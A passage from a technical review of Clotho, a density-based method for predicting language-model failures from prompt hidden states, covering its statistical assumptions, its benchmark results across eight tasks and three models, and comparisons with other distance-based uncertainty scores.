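Density can also mislead when it ignores the direction in which failures lie. For a second illustration, let each vector be a single number. Passing inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failing inputs follow one with mean 1 and the same spread. The ratio of failing to passing density is

exp(−(h − 1)²/2) / exp(−h²/2) = exp(h − ½)

This always rises with h, so the best possible score is h itself. Its AUROC is the chance that a random failing value F exceeds a random passing value P. The difference F − P has mean 1 and variance 2, so

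AUROC of the best score = Φ(1/√2) = 0.76

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The surprise score depends only on the distance from 0. Its AUROC is the chance that |F| is greater than |P|, which is the same as F² being greater than P², or (F − P)(F + P) being positive. Both factors have mean 1 and variance 2, and they are independent because F and P have equal variances. Each is positive with probability 0.76. The product is positive when both are positive or both are negative:

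AUROC of distance = 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64

The loss comes from inputs on the left. Inputs at −2 and 2 have the same surprise, but if half of all inputs pass, the chance of failure is 8% at −2 and 82% at 2.

Other arrangements of the failing inputs give very different results, even though the passing inputs, and therefore the density model, stay exactly the same:

| Failing inputs | AUROC of surprise | Best possible AUROC |
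|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation ½ | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Density gives the best possible ranking when failures scatter widely around the passing inputs, but exactly the wrong one when failures cluster tightly at the centre. Zhang and Wischik use an example of tight clustering to explain a well-known puzzle in image research, where a density model trained on photographs of objects gave higher density to photographs of house numbers. They quote one explanation, that the house-number images have roughly the same mean as the object photographs but vary less.

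High density at a point also doesn't mean that anyone has observed a passing input there. In ten dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, but only about one input in 5,800 falls within one unit of the centre. Most lie about three units away. A reference set of 500 passing inputs would probably contain none near the centre, yet a failing input at the centre would receive the lowest possible surprise.

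### Does the vector reflect difficulty?

A density score also requires vectors that carry information about difficulty, a task and prompt template that stay the same, a reference set that covers the easy inputs, and correct labels. Its ranking should not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

If passing and failing inputs had identical distributions of vectors, the formula above would give every input the same chance of failure, 1 − π, and no score based on the vectors could predict which inputs fail. Yoon and colleagues looked for a difference in an exploratory study of Llama 3.1 8B before they built Clotho. They plotted inputs from all eight tasks in two dimensions, coloured by how many of ten answers were correct, and saw that easy and hard inputs partly separated. On the spelling task, failing inputs tended to lie away from the dense region of passing ones.

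The table gives their Fisher ratios, which measure that separation, for three tasks. The PCA directions came from passing inputs of the same task in one column and of a different task in the other.

| Task | Directions from the same task | Directions from another task |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.736 | 0.314 |
| Odd numbers | 0.593 | 0.246 |
| JSON repair | 0.101 | 0.015 |

For scale, the two bell curves with means 0 and 1 have a Fisher ratio of 0.5 under the usual one-dimensional formula. The spelling and odd-number tasks are above that, and JSON repair is far below it. The JSON vectors could still contain information about difficulty, because the Fisher ratio compares only the groups' centres and the JSON inputs form several clusters. For example, if passing inputs formed two clusters at −5 and 5 and failing inputs formed one at 0, the ratio would be zero even though the groups would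 be easy to tell apart.

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a real separation could still come from something other than difficulty. If long lists of numbers are both rare and hard, for example, a density score might predict failures through length alone. It would then miss a short list that is hard for another reason.

### One task and one template

The eight tasks form tight clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.958 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score compares each input's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The two tasks closest to each other were spelling correction and fixing typos from GitHub, as one would expect.

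The grouping of vectors by task is limited evidence for the method. Every prompt in a task contains the same instruction, and the instructions differ between tasks, so the vectors would probably group this way even if they held no information about difficulty. The Fisher ratios are more informative. They fell by more than half in all three tasks when the directions came from outside the task, so a density model needs reference inputs from the task it will score.

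Rewording the instruction within one task could also distort the predictions. Suppose an edit moves every vector in the one-number example 3 units to the right, so that an input at −2 is now at 1 and one at 2 is now at 5. The two inputs used to have equal surprise, but under the old density model the second now looks far more likely to fail, even if the model answers both as well as before. Yoon and colleagues kept each task's instruction fixed, so their results don't show how far an ordinary edit would move the vectors. It is safest to recompute the reference vectors after any edit and to check the labels again, since the edit may also change which inputs pass.

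### Covering the easy inputs

If the reference set has no examples from an easy group, the whole group will look likely to fail. In the example with three regions, region B holds 5% of the inputs. Ten inputs chosen at random would miss it 60% of the time, and a hundred would miss it 0.6% of the time. A rarer group would need more labels.

The density of passing inputs also depends on how the tester chooses which inputs to label. Let q(h) be the density of the labelled inputs. The density of those that pass is then proportional to q(h) P(pass|h). If the tester chooses inputs at random, q(h) equals p(h), and rarity still affects the score. If the labelled inputs cover the space evenly, q(h) is constant, and the passing density is proportional to the pass rate.

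If the tester labeled 50 inputs from each region, about 36 would pass in A, 50 in B and 30 in C. Region C would now have the lowest passing density and B the highest, so the surprise score would rank the regions correctly without any model of the failing inputs.

Clotho's rule of picking remote inputs pushes the reference set toward broader coverage, though Yoon and colleagues don't make this argument for it. The effect is probably limited, because splitting each of ten dimensions in half creates 1,024 cells, about twice the number of labels. Coverage is even harder for a model that fails often, because most labels add nothing to the passing density. Mistral 7B passes only 31% of the JSON inputs, against 67% for Llama, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that Mistral's passing inputs form smaller and more fragmented clusters.

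### Reliable labels

A few random labelling mistakes may do little harm. Guérin and colleagues tested this with a monitor that draws a box around the reference vectors and flags anything outside it. They fitted it once to all the training images and once to only those the network classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, averaged over 54 test settings, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 0.68. The gain was small, but there were few images to remove. One of the networks had misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images.

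Language model tasks can have far more failures. If Clotho included failing inputs in its density for Mistral 7B on the odd-number task, about 92% of the reference vectors would come from failures, and the score would mostly measure how much each input differed from the failing ones.

Systematic labeling mistakes are more serious than random ones. If an automatic checker accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, the inputs that produce it enter the reference set as passing, and similar inputs will look safe. Estimating the ratio of densities would not fix this, because it relies on the same labels.

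### The choice of coordinates

Density is an amount per unit of space, so it changes when the space is stretched. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much this can matter even when the density model has no error. For example, suppose the passing inputs follow a standard bell curve, and we replace each number with its percentile, so that 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. This loses no information, since the percentiles can be converted back. But percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere in that range, and every input has a surprise of zero.

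Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for almost any ranking of inputs, there is a reversible change of coordinates under which the density produces that ranking. They conclude that a density score relies on an unstated assumption that the chosen representation suits the purpose.

The ratio of two densities doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities at a point by the same local stretching factor, which cancels. Reversible linear changes, such as rotating the space or rescaling its axes, also preserve a ranking by density, because the stretching factor is the same at every point. Nonlinear changes can alter the ranking, and a transformer makes one at every layer.

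Yoon and colleagues compared layers. Taking the vectors from halfway up the model instead of two-thirds lowered the average correlation between scores and pass rates by 12.5%, and taking them from one-third of the way up lowered it by 38.8%. Llama and Mistral did about as well at halfway as at two-thirds, while Gemma tended to do better with deeper layers. The difference may come partly from coordinates and partly from later layers having processed the prompt further, but the comparison can't separate the two. Either way, the layer is a setting to check for each model.

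### The objection that density answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detection is flawed in principle, because it measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features almost entirely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54.

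Even when the features do differ, detection depends on which of them the detector uses. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance using the directions that worked best for a given set of foreign images, which raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. A real detector could not choose these directions without examples of the foreign images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

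They also found that a better density model can be a worse detector. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to image features, then deliberately degraded its covariance in steps. Its fit to the normal data got worse at each step, while its detection of foreign images improved. The same thing happens in the one-number illustration above. The correct density model has its centre at 0 and an AUROC of 0.64. Moving the centre to −1 makes the model fit the passing inputs less well but raises the AUROC to 0.75, because failing inputs are now more often farther from the centre than passing ones.

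The argument carries over to failure prediction by putting "failing" in place of "foreign". A defender of density scores can still make several replies.

Zhang and Wischik, who favour the ratio, accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers. A tester may want to know which inputs lie outside what the passing examples cover, whether or not the model fails on them. For that purpose, flagging region B is sensible because the reference set contains little evidence about it. This argument doesn't help a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible.

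A more practical reply is that the ratio requires a model of the failing inputs, and the failures seen so far may not resemble later ones. Li and colleagues' own results support this. They trained a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice. Assuming a constant density for failing inputs may be more cautious than relying on a badly chosen set of failures. Bishop's original method makes this assumption, so Zhang and Wischik treat density scoring as a special case of the ratio.

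*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of comparison data matters. The researchers estimated the ratio with a classifier, without fitting any density. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of inputs from two sources gives an input probability p of coming from the first, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). Their normal data was a set of object photographs, and their comparison data was either cropped and enlarged copies of those photographs or a large general image collection. Tested on photographs of scenes, the scores had an AUROC of 0.37 with the cropped copies and 0.97 with the general collection. With a different set of object photographs as the normal data, the cropped copies did better, at 0.95 against 0.84.

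Clotho also avoids part of Li and colleagues' criticism, because failing inputs help determine how many dimensions it uses. These failures come from the same task the tester wants to score, so they should be a better guide than an arbitrary set of foreign images. But they affect only how many PCA directions Clotho keeps, not how PCA ranks them.

The failing inputs that Clotho labels could also be used to estimate the missing half of the ratio, the density of failing inputs. For future work, Yoon and colleagues similarly suggest fitting models of failing inputs, possibly one for each type of failure, alongside the model of passing inputs.

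## How well did the method predict failures in its main test?

Clotho's own evaluation is the fullest test of whether real failing inputs tend to lie where passing ones are rare. The evaluation, which Yoon and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, covered eight tasks and three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With 500 labelled inputs per task, Clotho's surprise score had an average AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.655 for Mahalanobis distance. Results for single tasks ranged from 0.571, not much better than guessing, to 0.905.

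### Tasks and models

Yoon and colleagues chose datasets with thousands of inputs and avoided open-ended question answering because its answers are hard to check automatically. The last three columns give the share of inputs each model passed.

| Task | What the model must do | Inputs | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Add up the odd numbers in a list | 6,000 | 59% | 57% | 8% |
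| JSON repair | Repair invalid JSON | 6,563 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| Topics | Sort news articles by topic | 7,600 | 81% | 77% | 75% |
| Model names | Find names of machine learning models in abstracts | 9,810 | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| Typos | Correct typos from GitHub edits | 10,000 | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Spelling | Correct misspelt words | 10,000 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Parts of speech | Identify nouns, verbs and so on | 15,359 | 79% | 74% | 68% |
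| Syntax bugs | Find the faulty line in Python code | 20,518 | 40% | 34% | 28% |

The odd-number instruction comes from *Adding Odd Numbers with LLMs* in the Prompt Engineering Guide, an online guide to writing prompts. An example there lists 15, 32, 5, 13, 82, 7 and 1, and states that the odd numbers add up to an even number. The model has to pick out the odd numbers, add them and say whether the sum (41) is odd or even. In Clotho's version, the numbers are random and the model has to give the sum of the odd ones.

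The syntax-bug task comes from *Bug In The Code Stack* (2024), a benchmark that joins short blocks of Python into a longer program and inserts one syntax error, such as a missing bracket. All three models failed on most of these inputs.

For each of the 24 combinations of task and model, Clotho built its reference set and then scored inputs outside it. The 500 labeled inputs made up 2.4% of the syntax-bug inputs and 8.3% of the odd-number inputs, averaging 5.4% across tasks. The results below are averages over ten repetitions.

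Yoon and colleagues compared Clotho with three other pre-generation scores: Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, prompt likelihood, and a basic Gaussian mixture. The mixture always has five clusters and ten dimensions, and it uses randomly chosen reference inputs.

### The average and the range

Each cell gives the AUROC of Clotho first and of Mahalanobis distance second.

| Task | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
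|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 0.714 / 0.609 | 0.790 / 0.609 | 0.883 / 0.823 |
| Syntax bugs | 0.905 / 0.836 | 0.714 / 0.593 | 0.717 / 0.679 |
| Spelling | 0.869 / 0.871 | 0.748 / 0.776 | 0.649 / 0.663 |
| JSON repair | 0.764 / 0.642 | 0.690 / 0.583 | 0.793 / 0.702 |
| Model names | 0.696 / 0.595 | 0.758 / 0.684 | 0.788 / 0.702 |
| Typos | 0.737 / 0.756 | 0.731 / 0.754 | 0.587 / 0.575 |
| Topics | 0.640 / 0.588 | 0.618 / 0.557 | 0.580 / 0.539 |
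| Parts of speech | 0.648 / 0.568 | 0.601 / 0.516 | 0.571 / 0.508 |

Clotho has the higher value in 19 of the 24 combinations, but only three of its values are above 0.8, and eight are below 0.65. Its results on topics and parts of speech are weak with every model.

Suppose someone uses the scores to set off an alarm on risky inputs, and the scores of passing and failing inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. An alarm that flags 10% of the passing inputs would then flag 15% of the failing ones at an AUROC of 0.571, 32% at 0.716 and 72% at 0.905.

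In Yoon and colleagues' table, both scores separate passing from failing inputs with statistical significance in every case except Mahalanobis distance on parts of speech with Mistral, where the p-value is 0.21. They nonetheless write that the separation is significant in every case. With thousands of inputs, even weak separation can be statistically significant. For example, Clotho's AUROC of 0.580 for topics with Mistral has a p-value of two in a million.

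The results were similar when measured by the rank correlation between scores and pass rates. Clotho had the highest correlation in 14 of the 24 combinations (including one tie with the basic mixture), the basic mixture in seven and Mahalanobis distance in three. The average correlation over all 24 was 0.37 for Clotho, 0.30 for the basic mixture and 0.26 for Mahalanobis distance.

Prompt likelihood did much worse. Its correlation with pass rates stayed between −0.10 and 0.14 on six of the tasks. On the other two, odd numbers and model names, the correlation was negative with all three models and reached −0.43, so prompts with more predictable wording failed more often. Yoon and colleagues conclude that prompt likelihood has no meaningful correlation with pass rates, which is too strong for those two tasks.

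For odd numbers with Mistral, the correlation of −0.434 is as strong as Clotho's 0.432, so a tester who knew to reverse the ranking would have done equally well without fitting a density model. However, the tester would need some labels to find out which way to rank, and neither direction would have helped much on the other six tasks.

### Failures among the first hundred

A tester who can check only a hundred inputs cares mainly about the top of the ranking. On average, 80.4% of Clotho's hundred highest-scoring inputs were failures, compared with 73.1% for Mahalanobis distance and about 39% for a random order. For Clotho, the share of failures fell to 75% in the top 300 and 71% in the top 500.

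Nearly all of Clotho's lead over Mahalanobis distance comes from four of the 24 combinations. For odd numbers with Llama, Clotho's top hundred inputs contained 96 failures. The top hundred by Mahalanobis distance contained 29, fewer than the 38 in a random order. Mahalanobis distance also did worse than random on model names with all three models. The inputs farthest from its single centre were easier than average, like the rare but easy region B in the earlier example. In the other 20 combinations, Clotho's lead averages about one failure per hundred inputs.

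On the parts-of-speech task with Mistral, Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing over the whole dataset, with an AUROC of 0.508. Yet 92 of the 100 inputs it ranks as most likely to fail do fail, compared with 87 for Clotho and 28 for a random ordering. Presumably a small group of very unusual sentences fails almost every time. Mistral fails about 4,900 inputs in this task, so the top hundred barely affect the AUROC. A score can therefore be useful for choosing a hundred inputs to check even when it is nearly useless for filtering the whole dataset.

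### Where the mixture helps

Clotho outperforms Mahalanobis distance most on tasks whose inputs form several clusters, which a single centre fits badly. Averaged over the three models, Clotho's AUROC was 0.80 on odd numbers and 0.75 on JSON repair, compared with 0.68 and 0.64 for Mahalanobis distance.

Spelling inputs form one large cloud, with passing inputs towards one end and failing inputs towards the other. A single centre is enough here, and Mahalanobis distance had a slightly higher AUROC than Clotho with all three models. Typo inputs have a similar layout, and Mahalanobis distance also had a slightly higher AUROC for them with Gemma and Llama. For spelling with Gemma, the difference was only 0.002, while Clotho's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.04 between repetitions.

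On topic classification, the basic mixture beat Clotho with every model. Its correlations were 0.34, 0.35 and 0.23, compared with 0.24, 0.25 and 0.17 for Clotho. The two methods differ only in how they choose reference inputs and whether they adjust the numbers of clusters and dimensions, so at least one of Clotho's refinements made its ranking worse on this task. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a few clusters and a random sample work well enough when the inputs form a more continuous cloud.

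More than half of Clotho's average lead over the basic mixture comes from the odd-number task, where Clotho's mean correlation was 0.47 and the mixture's was 0.14. Without that task, the averages would be 0.36 and 0.32. The paper gives no AUROC or top-hundred results for the basic mixture. The headline comparison is with a score that assumes a single cluster, so we can't tell how much of the gain in AUROC the basic mixture would have achieved.

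### Labels, sampling and layers

Clotho gets most of its accuracy with fewer than 500 labels. Its average correlation was 0.33 with 100 labels and 0.37 with 500. It rose much more on some tasks, from 0.56 to 0.70 for syntax bugs with Gemma and from 0.44 to 0.56 for JSON repair with Mistral. For spelling, it fell slightly with all three models.

The choice of inputs to label also affected the correlation. Clotho's even split between uncertain and remote inputs gave a correlation 16% higher than random selection and 2.5% higher than picking only remote inputs. These are relative differences, so a correlation of 0.37 with the split would correspond to about 0.32 with random selection.

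The even split did slightly better overall than picking only remote inputs, but not with every model. It was 10% better with Gemma and 8% better with Llama, but picking only remote inputs was 10% better with Mistral. This may be because Mistral's passing inputs are more scattered.

Layer depth had a larger effect. If the drops given earlier are applied to the average correlation of 0.37, it would fall to about 0.33 at the halfway layer and 0.23 at the layer one-third of the way up. Moving to the halfway layer would therefore lower the correlation about as much as cutting the labels from 500 to 100. At the one-third layer, Clotho would do worse than plain Mahalanobis distance does at the two-thirds layer.

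### What the design leaves open

The evaluation used small models released in 2023 and 2024, which failed on 41% of inputs on average. The failure rate for a single task and model ranged from 12% to 92%. The new inputs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, so the evaluation didn't test how well the method predicts failures when users' requests change over time.

Clotho's majority rule also leaves out less frequent failures. An input that the model gets wrong in four runs out of ten counts as passing, and Clotho may use it as an example of what the model handles well.

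Rarer failures can matter too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 safety-test prompts, and 4,923 of them drew no unsafe answer in five runs. In a separate set of 150 runs, 790 of those 4,923 prompts drew at least one unsafe answer. Clotho's rule would classify nearly all of these 790 prompts as passing, so its results give little evidence of how well a density score would find them.

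Clotho's scores might also reflect prompt length. *Bug In The Code Stack* found that models tend to do worse as the code gets longer, and long lists of numbers are probably harder to add than short ones. According to *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the number of tokens in a prompt predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will be correct. Yoon and colleagues do not report how well length alone would have ranked their inputs.

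Prompt length does not predict failures reliably for every model. When Broadwater and Broadwater picked the longest 10% of the prompts without an observed failure, they found 64% more hidden failures than random selection did with Gemma 3n E4B, but 18% fewer with Qwen. Still, measuring length takes almost no computation, so a method that requires hundreds of labels should at least beat it.

Other visible features, such as length, subject and keywords, could also matter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes that hidden states count as evidence of internal information only to the extent that they outperform a classifier using those features.

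The difference can be large. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model would solve logic problems, before it had stated an answer. Token probabilities and six facts about each problem, including its length and the number of proof steps, gave an AUROC of 0.681. Hidden states alone gave 0.683, and adding them to the other features gained only about 0.05. (One of the six facts was which option was correct, which a tester normally wouldn't know.)

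Some of Clotho's datasets also mix sources. The model-name task, for example, combines real abstracts with ones GPT-4o wrote. Suppose two sources supply equal numbers of inputs, and the model passes 80% from one and 40% from the other. A score based only on the source would have an AUROC of 0.71, even though it couldn't rank inputs within either source. Yoon and colleagues don't break down their results by source, so it is unclear whether differences between sources raised Clotho's AUROC. If they did, the method would be less useful to someone whose inputs all come from one source.

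The most obvious missing comparison is with a classifier trained on the same 500 labels. On a task like spelling, where passing and failing inputs lie towards opposite ends of a single cluster, even a linear classifier might predict failures better than distance from a centre. The evaluation shows that density can predict failures, but it doesn't show that a density model is the best use of the labels.

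### What to expect on one task

Clotho's results on individual tasks differ from the average. They depend partly on the type of task, and Clotho did well on arithmetic and syntax bugs but badly on topic classification. They also depend on the model. Clotho's AUROC for spelling was 0.87 with Gemma and 0.65 with Mistral.

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) found similar variation when they tested older surprise scores on 17 code classifiers. They used the scores to select 200 inputs at a time. On a task about technical debt (shortcuts in code that need fixing later), selection guided by Mahalanobis distance typically found 108 failures, compared with 80 for random selection. On vulnerability detection, it found 72, compared with 77 for random selection. These results do not carry over directly to Clotho, because the classifiers had known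 training data to serve as the reference.

The results are also averages over ten runs, while a user would get only one. For model names with Gemma, Clotho's top hundred inputs contained 45 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 18. A random order would put 34 failures in the top hundred, so an unlucky run of Clotho could easily do worse than chance.

Clotho's results are less impressive when most inputs fail anyway. For odd numbers with Mistral, 99.9% of the hundred inputs it ranked highest failed, but 91.4% would have failed in a random order. The result for spelling with Gemma is much more useful, because 87% failed, compared with 12% in a random order.

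Alarms are less likely to be correct when failures are rare. In the bell-curve illustration, with an AUROC of 0.716 and false alarms on 10% of passing inputs, about 69% of alarms would be correct if 41% of inputs failed, but about 6% would be correct if only 2% failed.

The size of the pool also matters. Clotho's top hundred were between 0.5% and 1.8% of the inputs left after labelling. A tester who labels 500 of 1,000 inputs would have to take the top 20% of the rest to get a hundred, and would probably find a smaller share of failures among them.

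A tester can measure the AUROC by labelling extra, randomly chosen inputs that are kept out of the reference set. If 40 of 100 such inputs failed, the margin of error would be about ±0.11 for a true AUROC near 0.72. A sample this size is enough to distinguish a score like the one for syntax bugs with Gemma from one that barely works, but too small to confirm Clotho's average lead of 0.06 over Mahalanobis distance.

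## What do other distance-based scores show about its reliability?

Clotho scores inputs one task at a time, using a vector computed before the model answers. Other researchers have tested similar distances under different conditions. Ren and colleagues looked for inputs from unfamiliar sources, then checked whether the model did worse on them, as did Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) in *RAINPROOF*. Vashurin and colleagues measured distances on the generated answer, and so did Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, scored prompts before generation, as Clotho does, but tried to predict whether a question had an answer.

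| Study | Vector | Reference set | What the score had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Average over the input tokens, or over the output tokens | Training documents or sentences | Source, then output quality |
| Darrin and colleagues | Last encoder layer, from the input | Training sentences | Source, then translation quality |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Average over the generated tokens | 1,000 training examples per dataset | Output quality |
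| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Each generated token separately | Tokens from good answers | Output quality |
| Du | Average over the prompt tokens | Answerable prompts | Answerability |

Like Clotho, Vazhentsev and colleagues built the reference set from cases the model had handled well. The other studies did not check this.

### Unfamiliar documents and bad summaries

Ren and colleagues used a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles. The relative Mahalanobis distance of the input separated BBC articles from Reddit stories, forum threads and chat conversations with an AUROC above 0.99. The AUROC was 0.83 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which are more similar to BBC articles.

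The researchers also tested whether distance predicted bad summaries. They took 100 documents from each of four collections and had three crowd workers rate each summary from 1 to 5. The table shows the average rating as a share of the maximum, then Kendall's correlation between each score and the ratings. A positive correlation means that documents with riskier scores tended to have worse summaries. Perplexity is high when the model gave the summary's tokens low probabilities, so it can be computed only after the summary is generated.

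| Documents | Average rating | Input distance | Perplexity of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 0.70 | 0.015 | 0.256 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.62 | −0.033 | 0.186 |
| Reddit stories | 0.45 | 0.017 | 0.081 |
| Chat conversations | 0.38 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| All four together | – | 0.336 | 0.300 |

Among BBC articles, distance had almost no relation to quality. With a sample of only 100, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.13 in either direction, so a weak relation remains possible. But perplexity had a correlation of 0.256 with quality on the same summaries. When Ren and colleagues merged the four collections, the correlation for distance rose to 0.336 and exceeded that for perplexity.

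An invented example shows how merging can do this. Suppose a test has four news articles and four chats. Within each group, distance is unrelated to summary quality, so three of the six pairs are in the right order and three are in the wrong order. But every chat is farther away than every news article and has a worse summary, so all 16 mixed pairs are in the right order. Kendall's correlation is therefore (22 − 6)/28 = 0.57 for the whole set, even though it is 0 within each group.

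In the real test, 60,000 of the 79,800 possible pairs (75%) contained documents from different collections. Distance separates BBC articles from chats almost perfectly, and the model summarises BBC articles much better, so the score ranks most of those pairs correctly. The merged figure therefore mostly measures how well the score distinguishes types of document.

A service that receives all four types would still improve the average quality of its summaries by refusing the most distant documents, most of which would be chats and Reddit stories. But a rule that refused all chats and Reddit stories would probably do about as well. Someone who only summarises BBC articles would gain almost nothing from the score. Clotho's results are for one task at a time, so differences between tasks can't inflate them, although mixed sources within a dataset still could.

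Ren and colleagues also combined perplexity and input distance by adding each document's percentile ranks on the two. On the merged collections, where inputs came from several sources, this raised the correlation from 0.300 with perplexity alone to 0.358. When all the inputs were BBC articles, the expected source, it lowered the correlation from 0.256 to 0.186.

Perplexity alone can be misleading when articles come from unfamiliar sources. On CNN articles, a common failure was for the model to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Perplexity was generally lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, so using it to predict failures would have marked the unfamiliar articles as safer. Distance usually distinguished the two groups. But within the CNN and Daily Mail collection, its correlation with summary quality was about zero, so it couldn't identify the bad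 summaries.

### Translation, where unfamiliar text can be easy

In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues trained an English–French translation model and fitted the reference Gaussian to 100,000 sentences from the model's training source. They measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic score that runs from 0 to 1. Input distance had a correlation of 0.147 with quality on held-out sentences from the training source and 0.195 on ten merged test sets. Perplexity had higher correlations, 0.309 and 0.286. Mahalanobis distance without the background correction had correlations of −0.081 and 0.007.

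Merging inflated the figure much less here, because the unfamiliar sources were not all hard:

| Test sentences | AUROC for detecting the source | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training source | – | 0.674 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 0.491 |

The Koran scored as unfamiliar, and the model translated it poorly. Legal texts had an AUROC below 0.5, which means they usually scored as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source itself. The score therefore failed to detect them as out-of-distribution, but it correctly indicated a low risk of failure, since the model translated legal texts better than anything else. Ren and colleagues found that nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test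 set.

The 2014 news sentences are the opposite case. Most of them scored as unfamiliar, yet the model translated them better than sentences from its own training source, so a filter that rejected them would have thrown away good translations.

Darrin and colleagues tested this kind of filter directly on small translation models, each built for one language pair. They set every filter to discard about 20% of the sentences from the expected source, then scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. One filter used the Mahalanobis distance of the input. Another used the likelihood of the finished translation, after some further tuning of the model.

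| Unfamiliar inputs | Filter | BLEU before | BLEU after | Share of all sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other subject areas | Mahalanobis distance | 46.2 | 45.4 | 37% |
| Other subject areas | Likelihood of the translation | 46.2 | 50.9 | 21% |
| Other languages | Mahalanobis distance | 50.1 | 55.3 | 30% |
| Other languages | Likelihood of the translation | 50.1 | 59.7 | 30% |

When the unfamiliar sentences came from other subject areas, such as medicine or parliamentary debates, the distance filter removed 63% of them, but the average quality fell slightly. The models translated these sentences nearly as well as familiar ones (BLEU 43.3 versus 46.9), so removing them could improve the average only a little.

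Translation models did poorly on sentences in the wrong language, with an average BLEU of 18.3. A model that translated Spanish, for example, often copied Catalan sentences into its output nearly unchanged. Filtering out the distant inputs improved results a lot, but filtering out the same share by likelihood improved them almost twice as much.

Clotho works within one source, so the best comparison with it is the filters' effect on sentences from the expected source. Discarding the most distant fifth of those sentences changed BLEU from 46.9 to 46.7 in the subject-area tests and from 60.5 to 60.6 in the language tests, so the distant sentences were evidently no harder to translate than the rest. Discarding a similar share by likelihood raised BLEU by 3.8 and 5.1 points, respectively.

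### The objection to a single Gaussian

Darrin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Mahalanobis distance modeling the data as a single cluster. For a text classifier, a separate Gaussian can be fitted to each class, but a translation model has no classes. In the paper's PCA plots of encoder states from two translation models, the points form several groups.

Clotho's mixture addresses the same concern. Darrin and colleagues did not test a mixture, but abandoned the hidden states and built detectors from the probabilities of the output tokens. One of these detectors, which needs no reference set, had an AUROC of 0.95 for other languages and 0.85 for other subject areas, compared with 0.92 and 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. It did worse in dialogue, at 0.79 compared with 0.84. A single Gaussian can therefore be a fairly good detector of unfamiliar text even when its shape does not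 match the data.

A closer fit to the reference inputs would not necessarily make the score a good predictor of failure. The reference set in these translation tests contained training sentences of every quality, so a mixture fitted to them would describe more accurately which sentences are common, including common ones that the model translates badly. On Clotho's spelling task, a single Gaussian fitted to passing inputs did slightly better than the mixture. The choice of reference inputs may matter at least as much as the number of clusters.

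### Distances measured on the answer

Density scores have worked well in text classification. According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, they often beat methods that require much more computation, such as running several copies of a model and comparing the predictions. Tests on large language models have mostly been disappointing. But the two main comparisons took their vectors from tokens that the model had already generated, so they provide little evidence about whether a prompt's vector can predict failure.

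Vashurin and colleagues ran their benchmark, LM-Polygraph, on the models Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. They averaged the last-layer states of all the generated tokens into one vector and measured its distance from the average for 1,000 training examples. They then rejected the riskiest answers first and tracked the quality of the ones that remained. Their summary measure is the prediction rejection ratio:

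rejection ratio = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

Each area lies under a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected. A ratio of 0 is no better than rejecting answers at random, 1 is perfect, and a negative ratio is worse than random.

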